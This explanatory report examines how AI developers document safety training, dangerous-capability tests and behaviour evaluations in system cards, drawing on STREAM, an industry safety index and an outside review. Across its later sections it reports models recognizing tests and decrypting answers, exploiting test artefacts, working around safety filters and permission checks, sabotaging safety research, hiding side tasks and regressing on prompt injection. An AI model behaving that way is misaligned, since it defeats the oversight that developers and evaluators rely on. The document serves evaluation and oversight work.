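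### What research papers add

Research papers are often more informative about training than the cards are. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists many such papers, including one on confining dangerous knowledge to separate parts of a model that the developer can switch off. OpenAI publishes similar work. Its Astra card mentions efforts to improve alignment through the choice of pretraining data, but readers have to look elsewhere for a related method's results.

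OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, between pretraining and fine-tuning. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. In more realistic tests, the two kinds of documents produced about the same results.

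This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose models kept the benefits of document training after reinforcement learning. The later training may explain the difference. Anthropic's experiment used reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which could reinforce what the documents taught, while OpenAI's used reasoning training, which might erase it. The documents and models also differed, so this is only a guess. Either way, a card's mention of "alignment data" in pretraining is very little reason to expect a safer model.

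Research papers also have gaps. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were no longer Anthropic's newest models. The choice was sensible because both models had finished pretraining before the blackmail scenarios became public, so their pretraining data could not have included those scenarios. But the researchers acknowledge that they lack systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scales, and they do not claim that the methods prevent reward hacking.

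The paper also doesn't give a recipe for any released model. Anthropic says it has used these techniques in every production model since Opus 4.5, along with more routine improvements to its data, practice environments and rewards. The paper's token counts come from its experiments, and readers can't tell how much of Opus 4.5's improvement came from the methods it describes. Researchers choose which experiments to write up, and successes make better papers than failures. OpenAI's negative result is useful partly because companies have little incentive to publish such results.

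### What secrecy protects

Developers' two main reasons for withholding details of training are the ones OpenAI gave in its GPT-4 report, competition and safety.

Companies have a much stronger commercial reason to withhold complete training recipes, including the full data mix, practice environments and supplier names, than to withhold summary facts about safety training. DeepSeek and Zhipu published detailed methods for training models to reason and write code, which are probably more useful to a rival than the number of refusal examples. Anthropic published its procedure for writing ethical advice, including the wording of some instructions it gave Claude. A company could report how much safety data it used, what kinds of judge scored the answers and how the results changed without helping competitors much.

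The argument that openness could help attackers deserves more weight. A list of every jailbreak in the training data would show an attacker which kinds were missing. If Anthropic had announced at Claude 4's release that the model's safety training included almost no tool use, it would have pointed attackers to a real weakness. By the time Anthropic published this about a year later, it had changed the training. Such a delay is reasonable for specific weaknesses, although it doesn't help someone deciding whether to trust the model on release day.

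Neither argument justifies hiding whether a developer trained on cases resembling a test whose score it publishes. The developer could disclose this in one sentence beside the score, without including any of the training cases. Attackers would learn little that they couldn't find out by trying the model, while readers would know whether a near-perfect score was evidence of safer behaviour or mostly of practice on similar cases.

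## What reports say about dangerous capabilities

The leading closed developers describe their dangerous-capability evaluations in much more detail than their safety training. Readers can usually find the scores and a verdict for each kind of risk, but it is much harder to find out how thoroughly the developer tried to bring out the model's abilities or what result would have changed the verdict. Four of the nine developers in the broadest recent comparison published almost nothing on the subject.

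### From a threat to a decision

A high score on a biology test does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. The developer has to connect the score to a threat and to a decision. OpenAI's virology test for GPT-6 Astra is a good example.

OpenAI started with the threat of a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. It assumed that one of the main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, such as working out why an experiment failed, so its test covers laboratory problems. The 322 questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

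The next step is elicitation, because a low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. OpenAI says it tried different prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages) "where relevant". It treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Astra scored 55.78%, a number that means little without a human baseline. On the same test, 36 virology experts had averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score needed to rank in the top fifth of experts. Astra exceeded the thresholds on this test and on two of the three others aimed at the same threat, so OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology. Under the company's safety framework, a model with that rating could give novices meaningful help with known threats and needs safeguards.

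Each of these steps involves choices that can change the result, such as how to count refusals. If c is the share of questions the model answered correctly and r is the share it refused, a developer can report c, which counts refusals as wrong answers; c/(1 − r), which leaves them out; or c + r, which counts them as correct. On another of OpenAI's tests, with 60 questions about laboratory know-how and a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% by the first method, about 86% by the second and 90% by the third. OpenAI relied on the 90% figure, which is the most cautious because it assumes the model knew every answer it withheld. A company that reported only the 63% figure would have put Astra below the threshold, even though that figure is accurate.

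### What STREAM covers

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which turns this chain into a checklist for release reports. They had consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups and applies to benchmarks (tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks) for chemical and biological risks.

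| Group | Criteria | What a report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and capability behind each test, the results that would show the capability is present or absent, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, the origin of the grading rules and the checks on them, and who or what graded the answers |
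| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods for getting the best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and how the testers obtained them, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its link to the evidence, results that would have overturned it, predictions about near-future performance, the time allowed for review before release, and notable disagreements |

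The standard makes an important distinction between results that "rule in" a capability and results that "rule out" one. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work and on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, but a score above 60% is only minor evidence of that skill, so harder tests are needed. Readers who see only the score can't tell which kind of conclusion it supports.

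STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself, so a developer gets none for a human baseline that readers would have to look up in the test's original paper. STREAM also measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as it described the test well enough for readers to notice the flaws.

### Three reports from spring 2025

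In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard they had helped write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, so their results probably overstate the quality of the industry's reporting. Two of them separately graded most of the tests, but only one did the first round of grading for Gemini. All three then settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment.

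Each criterion's score is the best result that any report achieved on any test. By this generous measure, eight of 23 criteria were fully met, eight were partly met, and seven were not met by any report. The standard has 28 criteria, but the total here is 23, probably because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

Individual tests did much worse than this composite. One test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met eight of 22. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23. No test in the Gemini report met more than five of 19.

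Reed and colleagues singled out three of the seven unmet criteria. None of the reports contained a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a description of the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The third omission is probably the most serious, because without that description readers can't tell whether the tests could have led to any other verdict. Anthropic and OpenAI were partial exceptions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, though not how they would combine into a verdict, and OpenAI had set thresholds internally.

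A detail as small as a test's answer format can affect whether a new model looks more capable than an older one. OpenAI tested o3 on an early version of the virology test it later used for Astra, in a format where the model had to choose a single correct answer. Both o3 and the earlier model o1 scored 59%, so o3 looked no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, where a model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

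Readers of the o3 report therefore missed a gain of nine percentage points, about a quarter of o1's score. The easier format probably hid the gain, because a model that recognizes one right answer gets full credit even if it is wrong about all the others. OpenAI also used a slightly different set of questions from the final version, which may be part of the explanation. OpenAI did not conceal anything. It stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But readers needed a warning that the easier format might not show a difference between the two models. In the same report, OpenAI did give a clear explanation of this kind for another test, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

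Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other published papers and found that Gemini beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology test, because they took the harder version and Gemini took the easier one. Even so, the human scores suggest that Gemini is about as good as experts or better on these tests, which readers could not tell from Google's comparison with earlier models. Unlike the other developers, Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology results.

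Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said the test covered "specific steps of the weaponization pathway" but did not describe the tasks. The questions could have required the model to recall facts or to plan a project, and a high score would be far more alarming if they required planning. One sample question, with the dangerous parts removed, would have shown which kind they were.

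These findings cover only one kind of risk in three reports from a single season. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### Nine developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies and more kinds of risk, in less depth. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators until June 3. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

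Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. (The institute also gives OpenAI's grade as C+ in one place, but C fits its score of 2.28 better, because a C+ is worth 2.3.)

The table gives each developer's grade for risk assessment rather than its overall grade, which also reflects subjects such as whistleblowing policies and military contracts. It also shows which dangerous capabilities each developer reported on, according to the institute.

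| Developer and model | Risk assessment grade | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
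| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported, with AI research | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D- | Reported | Reported | Not mentioned | Reported | Reported, with misalignment |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | F | No details | Capability score only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | F | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
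| DeepSeek, V4 | F | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | F | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

"Reported" means only that the institute found an account of some testing, and the depth varied widely. For cyber risks, OpenAI described hacking challenges, simulated networks, attempts on real software and tests by outside groups. xAI gave results on two benchmarks and didn't assign the model a risk level under its own safety framework. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the institute had to combine Google's short model card with the fuller report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro.

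The entry for GLM-5 shows why a score alone is not a safety claim. Z.ai reported that the model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find weaknesses in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the cyber risks of Opus 4.7. But Z.ai presented its score as a measure of capability and did not connect it to a threat, a threshold or a decision.

A developer marked "not mentioned" may still have run tests. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute acknowledges that public documents make it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It also notes that China has no binding national rules on assessing these risks. That may partly explain why Chinese companies publish less, but it can't explain the silence of Mistral, a French company. The tables may also be incomplete, since the institute's reviewers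 praised Alibaba for disclosing misaligned tendencies, yet the misalignment entry for Qwen 3.5 Max is blank.

Still, the omission is a serious problem for open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, releasing a model's weights is often irreversible. A closed developer that discovers a dangerous capability after release can add a filter or withdraw the model, but DeepSeek can't do either for copies people have already downloaded.

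### How hard developers tried

The Future of Life Institute found no account of elicitation for the same four models, and the accounts from the other five developers are hard to compare. One reason is the number of attempts a model gets. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time would therefore score 10% with one attempt, 72% with 12 and 96% with 30. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts for the GPT-5.5 figure it reported on one set of hacking challenges. Meta reported results for up to 30 attempts on another set, and Anthropic's headline figure for Opus 4.7 on that second set was for a single attempt. All of these choices are reasonable, since many attempts suit a threat in which the attacker can keep trying, and a single attempt is a better measure of reliability.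 But readers need to know how many attempts were allowed to interpret the score.

Developers also differed in how they removed the effects of safety training. The institute lists helpful-only or less-refusing versions for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but not for Google. For xAI, the institute lists only the removal of safeguards as an elicitation method. Meta ran its most sensitive biology tests on an isolated system without external tools. This was sensible for security but probably lowered the scores, and Meta called the results a lower bound.

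Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyber tests in its Deep Think mode, even though that mode gives it extra time to reason. A developer that tested only the mode it expected to be strongest could have underestimated the model.

The most direct evidence would come from a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. No developer in the index reported one for the model under review. Anthropic had run them for the earlier Opus 4.6, and Panoplia, a laboratory, had tested whether models including Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices with physical laboratory work more than the internet alone did. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomized trial since its card for GPT-5. So for newer models, developers mostly inferred from test questions how much a model would help a real person.

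### Judgement behind the thresholds

The institute also criticized companies for rarely setting quantitative thresholds. Anthropic, for example, gave two reasons for deciding that Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It saw no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, and the executive responsible for its safety framework judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. That judgement came from talking to employees and watching how they worked. Anthropic also tested the model on research tasks, but used the results only as supporting evidence.

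This is a reasonable way to answer the question, and perhaps better than any benchmark, since Anthropic's staff use the model every day. But nobody outside the company can repeat it, and the people making the judgement work for the company that wants to release the model.

Judgements about biology have become more difficult too. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for models that could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 as well, "with some uncertainty". These admissions are useful to readers, but they don't show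 how much stronger the next model would have to be to reach CB-2.

Setting a numerical threshold requires judgement. In one of OpenAI's tests for expert-level threats, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI set the threshold at an R² of 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. R² measures how much of the variation in the laboratory results the predictions account for. OpenAI wrote that choosing the threshold was difficult and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Publishing the threshold is still much better than leaving it unstated, because an outside biologist can see that Astra fell well short of it and can argue that it should have been 0.45.

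The main defence of looser thresholds is that the science is immature and developers need to weigh several kinds of evidence together. Reed and colleagues accept this, but ask developers to publish, before testing, an example of results that would suggest a higher risk than expected, and to revise it freely as they learn more. Developers seem to have little to lose by doing this.

### What newer cards changed

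OpenAI's reporting on the virology test has improved greatly since o3. The Astra card uses SecureBio's harder format and gives an expert baseline and a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) also includes the format in the test's name, "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting".

OpenAI has also become more open about tests that went wrong. It retired one protein test partly because some early versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from a variable with "single_true" in its name. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get toward turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated the result, because in one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a second version of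 the test using only flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

OpenAI made another improvement in November. The contents list of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests it used to assess each risk level from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which results matter to the decision, and is close to what STREAM recommends. Some of the new tests are small. In one, which OpenAI calls exploratory, models predict the outcomes of unpublished experiments, using 21 results from seven academics (OpenAI, quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

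The ratings have risen. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the level above High, for cyber. GPT-6.2 Astra kept that rating and also reached High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Its biology rating stayed at High, consistent with SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which concludes that there were mixed changes in biology and no distinct jump.

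OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra is a good test of how well readers can follow a developer's decision. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI described two such attacks. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, then took another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, which had more protections. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI published both findings and chose the higher rating. It is debatable whether two systems count as "many", but readers have less reason to worry about a rating that is too high than one that is too low, because a higher rating leads to more safeguards.

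Some of the gaps from 2025 remain. OpenAI describes its biology tests for Astra in detail but gives no sample questions. It gives specifics about elicitation for the attacks on the browser and operating system, where Astra had web access and up to 64 helper agents, but is vague about elicitation for the High-level biology tests. It also doesn't say how many tests a model has to pass before its rating changes. Astra exceeded three of four thresholds and got a High rating, but readers can't tell whether two would have been enough.

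### Details that could help attackers

Developers have good reason to leave out details that could help someone cause harm. A complete set of questions and answers about making a pathogen would itself be dangerous. A full account of elicitation may be even more dangerous, because the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance in a test could also help a criminal get that performance. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into because their users may not have installed the fixes yet. It also kept its detailed biological attack scenarios private.

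This objection applies to only a few of the STREAM criteria. Attackers gain almost nothing from learning how many questions a test has, how many times the developer ran it, how well experts did or what score would have changed the decision. These are also some of the most useful facts for interpreting a result. McCaslin and colleagues asked biosecurity experts and people familiar with testing at major AI companies to flag criteria that might be sensitive, then removed or changed the flagged criteria.

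One proposal is to publish sample questions with the dangerous parts blacked out. Its example asks for a way to enhance a pathogen by genetic modification, with the name of the pathogen, the trait and the steps of the answer hidden. Readers can still see that the question requires a long laboratory protocol rather than a single fact. OpenAI had already published redacted questions in a 2024 study. Publishing one question out of several hundred would hardly affect a score even if the question ended up in training data, which some developers may also worry about.

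Elicitation is harder, because removing the dangerous details could leave very little. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the full details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues counted withheld information as reported if there was such a statement. OpenAI did part of this for Astra by sharing its biological scenarios with "select trusted third parties", but did not name them in that passage or quote their conclusions. This approach depends on reviewers independent of the developer, and the Future of Life Institute found no independent review of safety evaluations for any of the nine models in its index.

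## What reports say about behaviour and safeguards

Developers also test how a model behaves. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, did better than its predecessor on some of these tests and worse on others, according to Anthropic's September 2026 card for the model.

### The bare model and the product

A model's score depends on the instructions and filters used with it. On a chatbot's website, the developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and filters that can block a question or an answer. Companies that build products on the model write their own instructions. Testers often remove the developer's protections altogether.

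OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant without system-level safeguards. Unless otherwise noted, the results in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) come from offline tests, run outside the live service. OpenAI generally treats those results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power applied to each answer. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic states which of the two configurations it used for each evaluation.

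Bare-model scores show how much protection remains if the filters fail, but they don't reliably indicate how often harmful answers reach users. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in single messages and longer conversations. The bare-model score therefore probably overstates the risk on the website, but it may be about right for a company that builds on the model without those instructions.

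### Refusals

To test refusals, a developer sends the model harmful requests, along with harmless ones on sensitive subjects, and counts how often it responds acceptably to each kind. Some tests use a single message and others a whole conversation.

The table shows the main behaviour results for Opus 5.5. Most come from Anthropic's summary at the front of the card, and the last comes from its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

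| Test | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Slightly worse than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances |
| Conversations about biological weapons | Better than Opus 5 |
| Conversations about tracking and surveillance | Worse than Opus 5 |
| Conversations about influence operations | Worse than Opus 5 |
| Child safety and mental health | Comparable to Opus 5 |
| Election integrity | Slightly lower than Opus 5, within the margin of error |
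| Malicious requests to the model as an agent | Lowest refusal rate of the models evaluated |
| Harmless and dual-use security tasks as an agent | Highest rate of assistance of the models evaluated |
| Prompt injection | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every test reported |
| Automated behavioural audit | Best scores of any model to date |

The summary describes these changes without figures, so someone who reads no further learns that the model got worse on surveillance, but not whether it now fails in one conversation in a hundred or one in five. The short safety paragraph near the top of the launch post lists only improvements, apart from a remark that the alignment testing "still has limits".

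Comparisons over a longer period are less reliable because Anthropic updated its surveillance test in June 2026, with the release of Claude Sonnet 5, to keep up with new threats. Surveillance scores from before June are not directly comparable with later ones. The update probably did not cause the decline between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, since both came out after it.

The two results on agent requests probably share a cause. A model that has become more willing to help with everything will assist more defenders and refuse fewer attackers, even if it is just as good at telling them apart. Opus 5.5 may also have become worse at telling them apart, but a reader would need both rates for each model to find out. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so its filters may stop many of the requests that the model accepts, though they now have more of them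 to stop.

Anthropic tested influence operations in two ways, and both results were worse for safety than Opus 5's. The first test measured willingness to help in conversations, where the released model handled harmful requests less well than Opus 5 had. The second measured the ability to plan and run a simulated covert campaign, using a helpful-only version with reduced safety training, which was more capable than Opus 5.

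The ability test also has weaknesses, which Anthropic acknowledged three weeks earlier. Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated, meaning that it was so easy that it no longer distinguished strong models from one another. Opus 5.5 scored slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the same test.

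Refusal scores don't measure how good an acceptable answer is. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objected that OpenAI's tests on mental health and self-harm check only whether the model broke a policy. A reply could follow every policy and still not help the person who needed it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards against jailbreaks and judged them about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. It said it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is more reassuring if the people searching were skilled and spent a long time on it. Anthropic also chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it works on reducing false alarms, so some of the protection comes from restrictions that also affect legitimate users.

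For GPT-5.5, Mowshowitz noted a slight regression on jailbreaks from GPT-5.4 Thinking and concluded that people who cared enough would still succeed.

Prompt injection attacks usually come from someone other than the user. OpenAI's score on one test of resistance to them fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, so the failure rate rose more than eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 tries would have a 4% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-5.4 Thinking and a 53% chance against GPT-5.5.

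That calculation may exaggerate the change in practice. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI doesn't describe exactly what it measured, and that 99.8% is too high for a realistic test. A test that an older model almost never fails can show that a new model is worse, but it is weak evidence of how either would do against a capable attacker.

Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported. But Anthropic also says in its summary that the model is more likely than previous ones to follow some malicious instructions.

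### Honesty

Developers use "honesty" for at least two different things. One is whether a model gets its facts right or admits that it doesn't know. The other is whether it will assert something it knows to be false.

Asked factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. According to Anthropic, its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. A net score can hide a change that matters to users. If the score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, a model with 60 right and 20 wrong out of 100 scores the same as one with 65 right and 25 wrong, although the second gives users a quarter more wrong answers.

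Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt instructed it to state something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. This finding concerns the companies that deploy the model as much as the model, because they write many of the system prompts. A customer could not tell from an overall honesty score which of these problems to expect.

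The choice of questions can also favor a new model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for factual errors on real conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. Those conversations are realistic, but because the earlier model had failed in all of them, a new model that was no more accurate overall would probably do better just by making different mistakes.

### Searches for deception and sabotage

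Anthropic's main test for misaligned behaviour is its automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude through simulated scenarios and scores its conduct. Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in its audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. However, the model also had the lowest refusal rate for malicious agent requests. The audit covers many kinds of behaviour, so a model can improve on most of them while becoming easier to misuse.

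The size of the audit limits what it can rule out. If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. For 2,000 trials, that is 0.15%. In internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitoring detected the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A test of 2,000 ordinary tasks would probably miss something that rare. The audit is more likely to catch it because Anthropic can design scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, but the resulting failure rates can't be taken as rates for ordinary use.

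The same monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and no long-term strategic deception. But Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in their written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which would make the lack of findings less reassuring.

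In one test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI took records of its staff's use of coding agents and had the new model continue from points in them, a method called resampling. GPT-5.5 appeared "slightly more misaligned" than GPT-5.4 Thinking across several categories, though nearly all of the difference was of low severity. Records of real work are probably harder for a model to recognize as a test than invented scenarios are. But they cover only situations that came up in one company's coding work, so they provide little evidence about rare emergencies or deliberate misuse.

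The two companies' findings can't be ranked. Anthropic reported its best audit scores to date and OpenAI reported a small decline, but they tested different situations, used different graders and compared their models with different earlier ones. A developer that looks for problems in real work and reports a slight decline may have a safer model than a developer that reports better scores on its own simulations.

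Outside testing doesn't settle the matter for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's launch post names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as one of its external evaluators just before mentioning the audit. But METR (2026) examined how much the model could speed up AI research and explicitly did not assess its alignment.

### An outside review of the Fable 5 card

Researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how Anthropic reports results like these. They compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. The main findings are in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

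CAISS found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because they depend on Anthropic's internal test software, its own evaluation methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public service doesn't offer. The OpenAI and Google cards had similar limitations.

CAISS's most serious criticism is about the ways Mythos 5 got worse. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks by working against attempts to test its behaviour. Its resistance to prompt injection and its handling of self-harm also got worse. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but CAISS considered it the clearest sign that the company had presented the model as better than the evidence showed, because the card lists the regressions without emphasis under a reassuring headline.

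The criticism of the presentation seems fair. In its summary, Anthropic described the model's results on harmful requests and user wellbeing as similar to those of previous models, and put the self-harm regressions below that. It also described a system prompt change to address the regressions. This change may well protect people who use Anthropic's own website, but companies that build on the model would have to add similar instructions themselves.

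Simula's summary gives the sevenfold increase without the two underlying rates. A rise from 1% to 7% would call for a different response than a rise from 10% to 70%, but either should be prominent in a summary, since people may rely on the model to help with safety research.

CAISS also criticized a hidden safeguard. Anthropic said in the first version of the card, as quoted by a reader on the forum Hacker News, that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining systems. It added that, unlike its protections for biology and cybersecurity, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Anthropic argued that recent models can accelerate their own development, and that the restriction would avoid helping the people most willing to break its rules against using Claude to build competing models.

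A safeguard like this makes other results harder to interpret, because an outside researcher who got poor answers about AI training couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic was restricting it.

Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic amended it to describe a different safeguard, which passes such requests to an Opus model, and said this safeguard no longer differed in nature from Fable 5's others. Simula's summary doesn't mention the change, possibly because CAISS worked from the first version.

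CAISS credited Anthropic with saying more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its models compare with others, even though Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. CAISS also found regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 comparable to those in the documentation for Mythos 5, and concluded that the problem extends across the leading developers.

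### When a model recognizes the test

Behaviour tests are informative only if a model acts the same way in a test as in real use. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes one way this can fail on BrowseComp, which measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

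That was a capability test, and recognizing it helped the model cheat. In a behaviour test, the main worry is that a model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, doubted that Claude Opus 4 was dangerously deceptive, but wondered while reading its card whether a deceptive model would have produced the same results. Bayes' rule gives this objection an exact form:

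odds that the model is safe after a pass = odds before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | deceptive)

Suppose a safe model would pass a test 95% of the time and a deceptive one 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9.5. If the deceptive model can recognize the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. Full disclosure doesn't solve this problem. A developer that reports that its model often recognizes tests helps readers discount a good score, but doesn't give them better evidence that the model is safe.

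The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's output includes a remark that it might be in a test. This count misses cases where the model detects a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's findings that such remarks became less common with Opus 4.6, but that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it.

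Anthropic therefore also looks at the model's internal workings, using a procedure described in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The share in which the model was aware of being tested could be higher, because a lower score can mean that it was aware but did not act on it.

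These figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. A model that believes it is in a harmless simulation might take risks it would otherwise avoid. Cheema found that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

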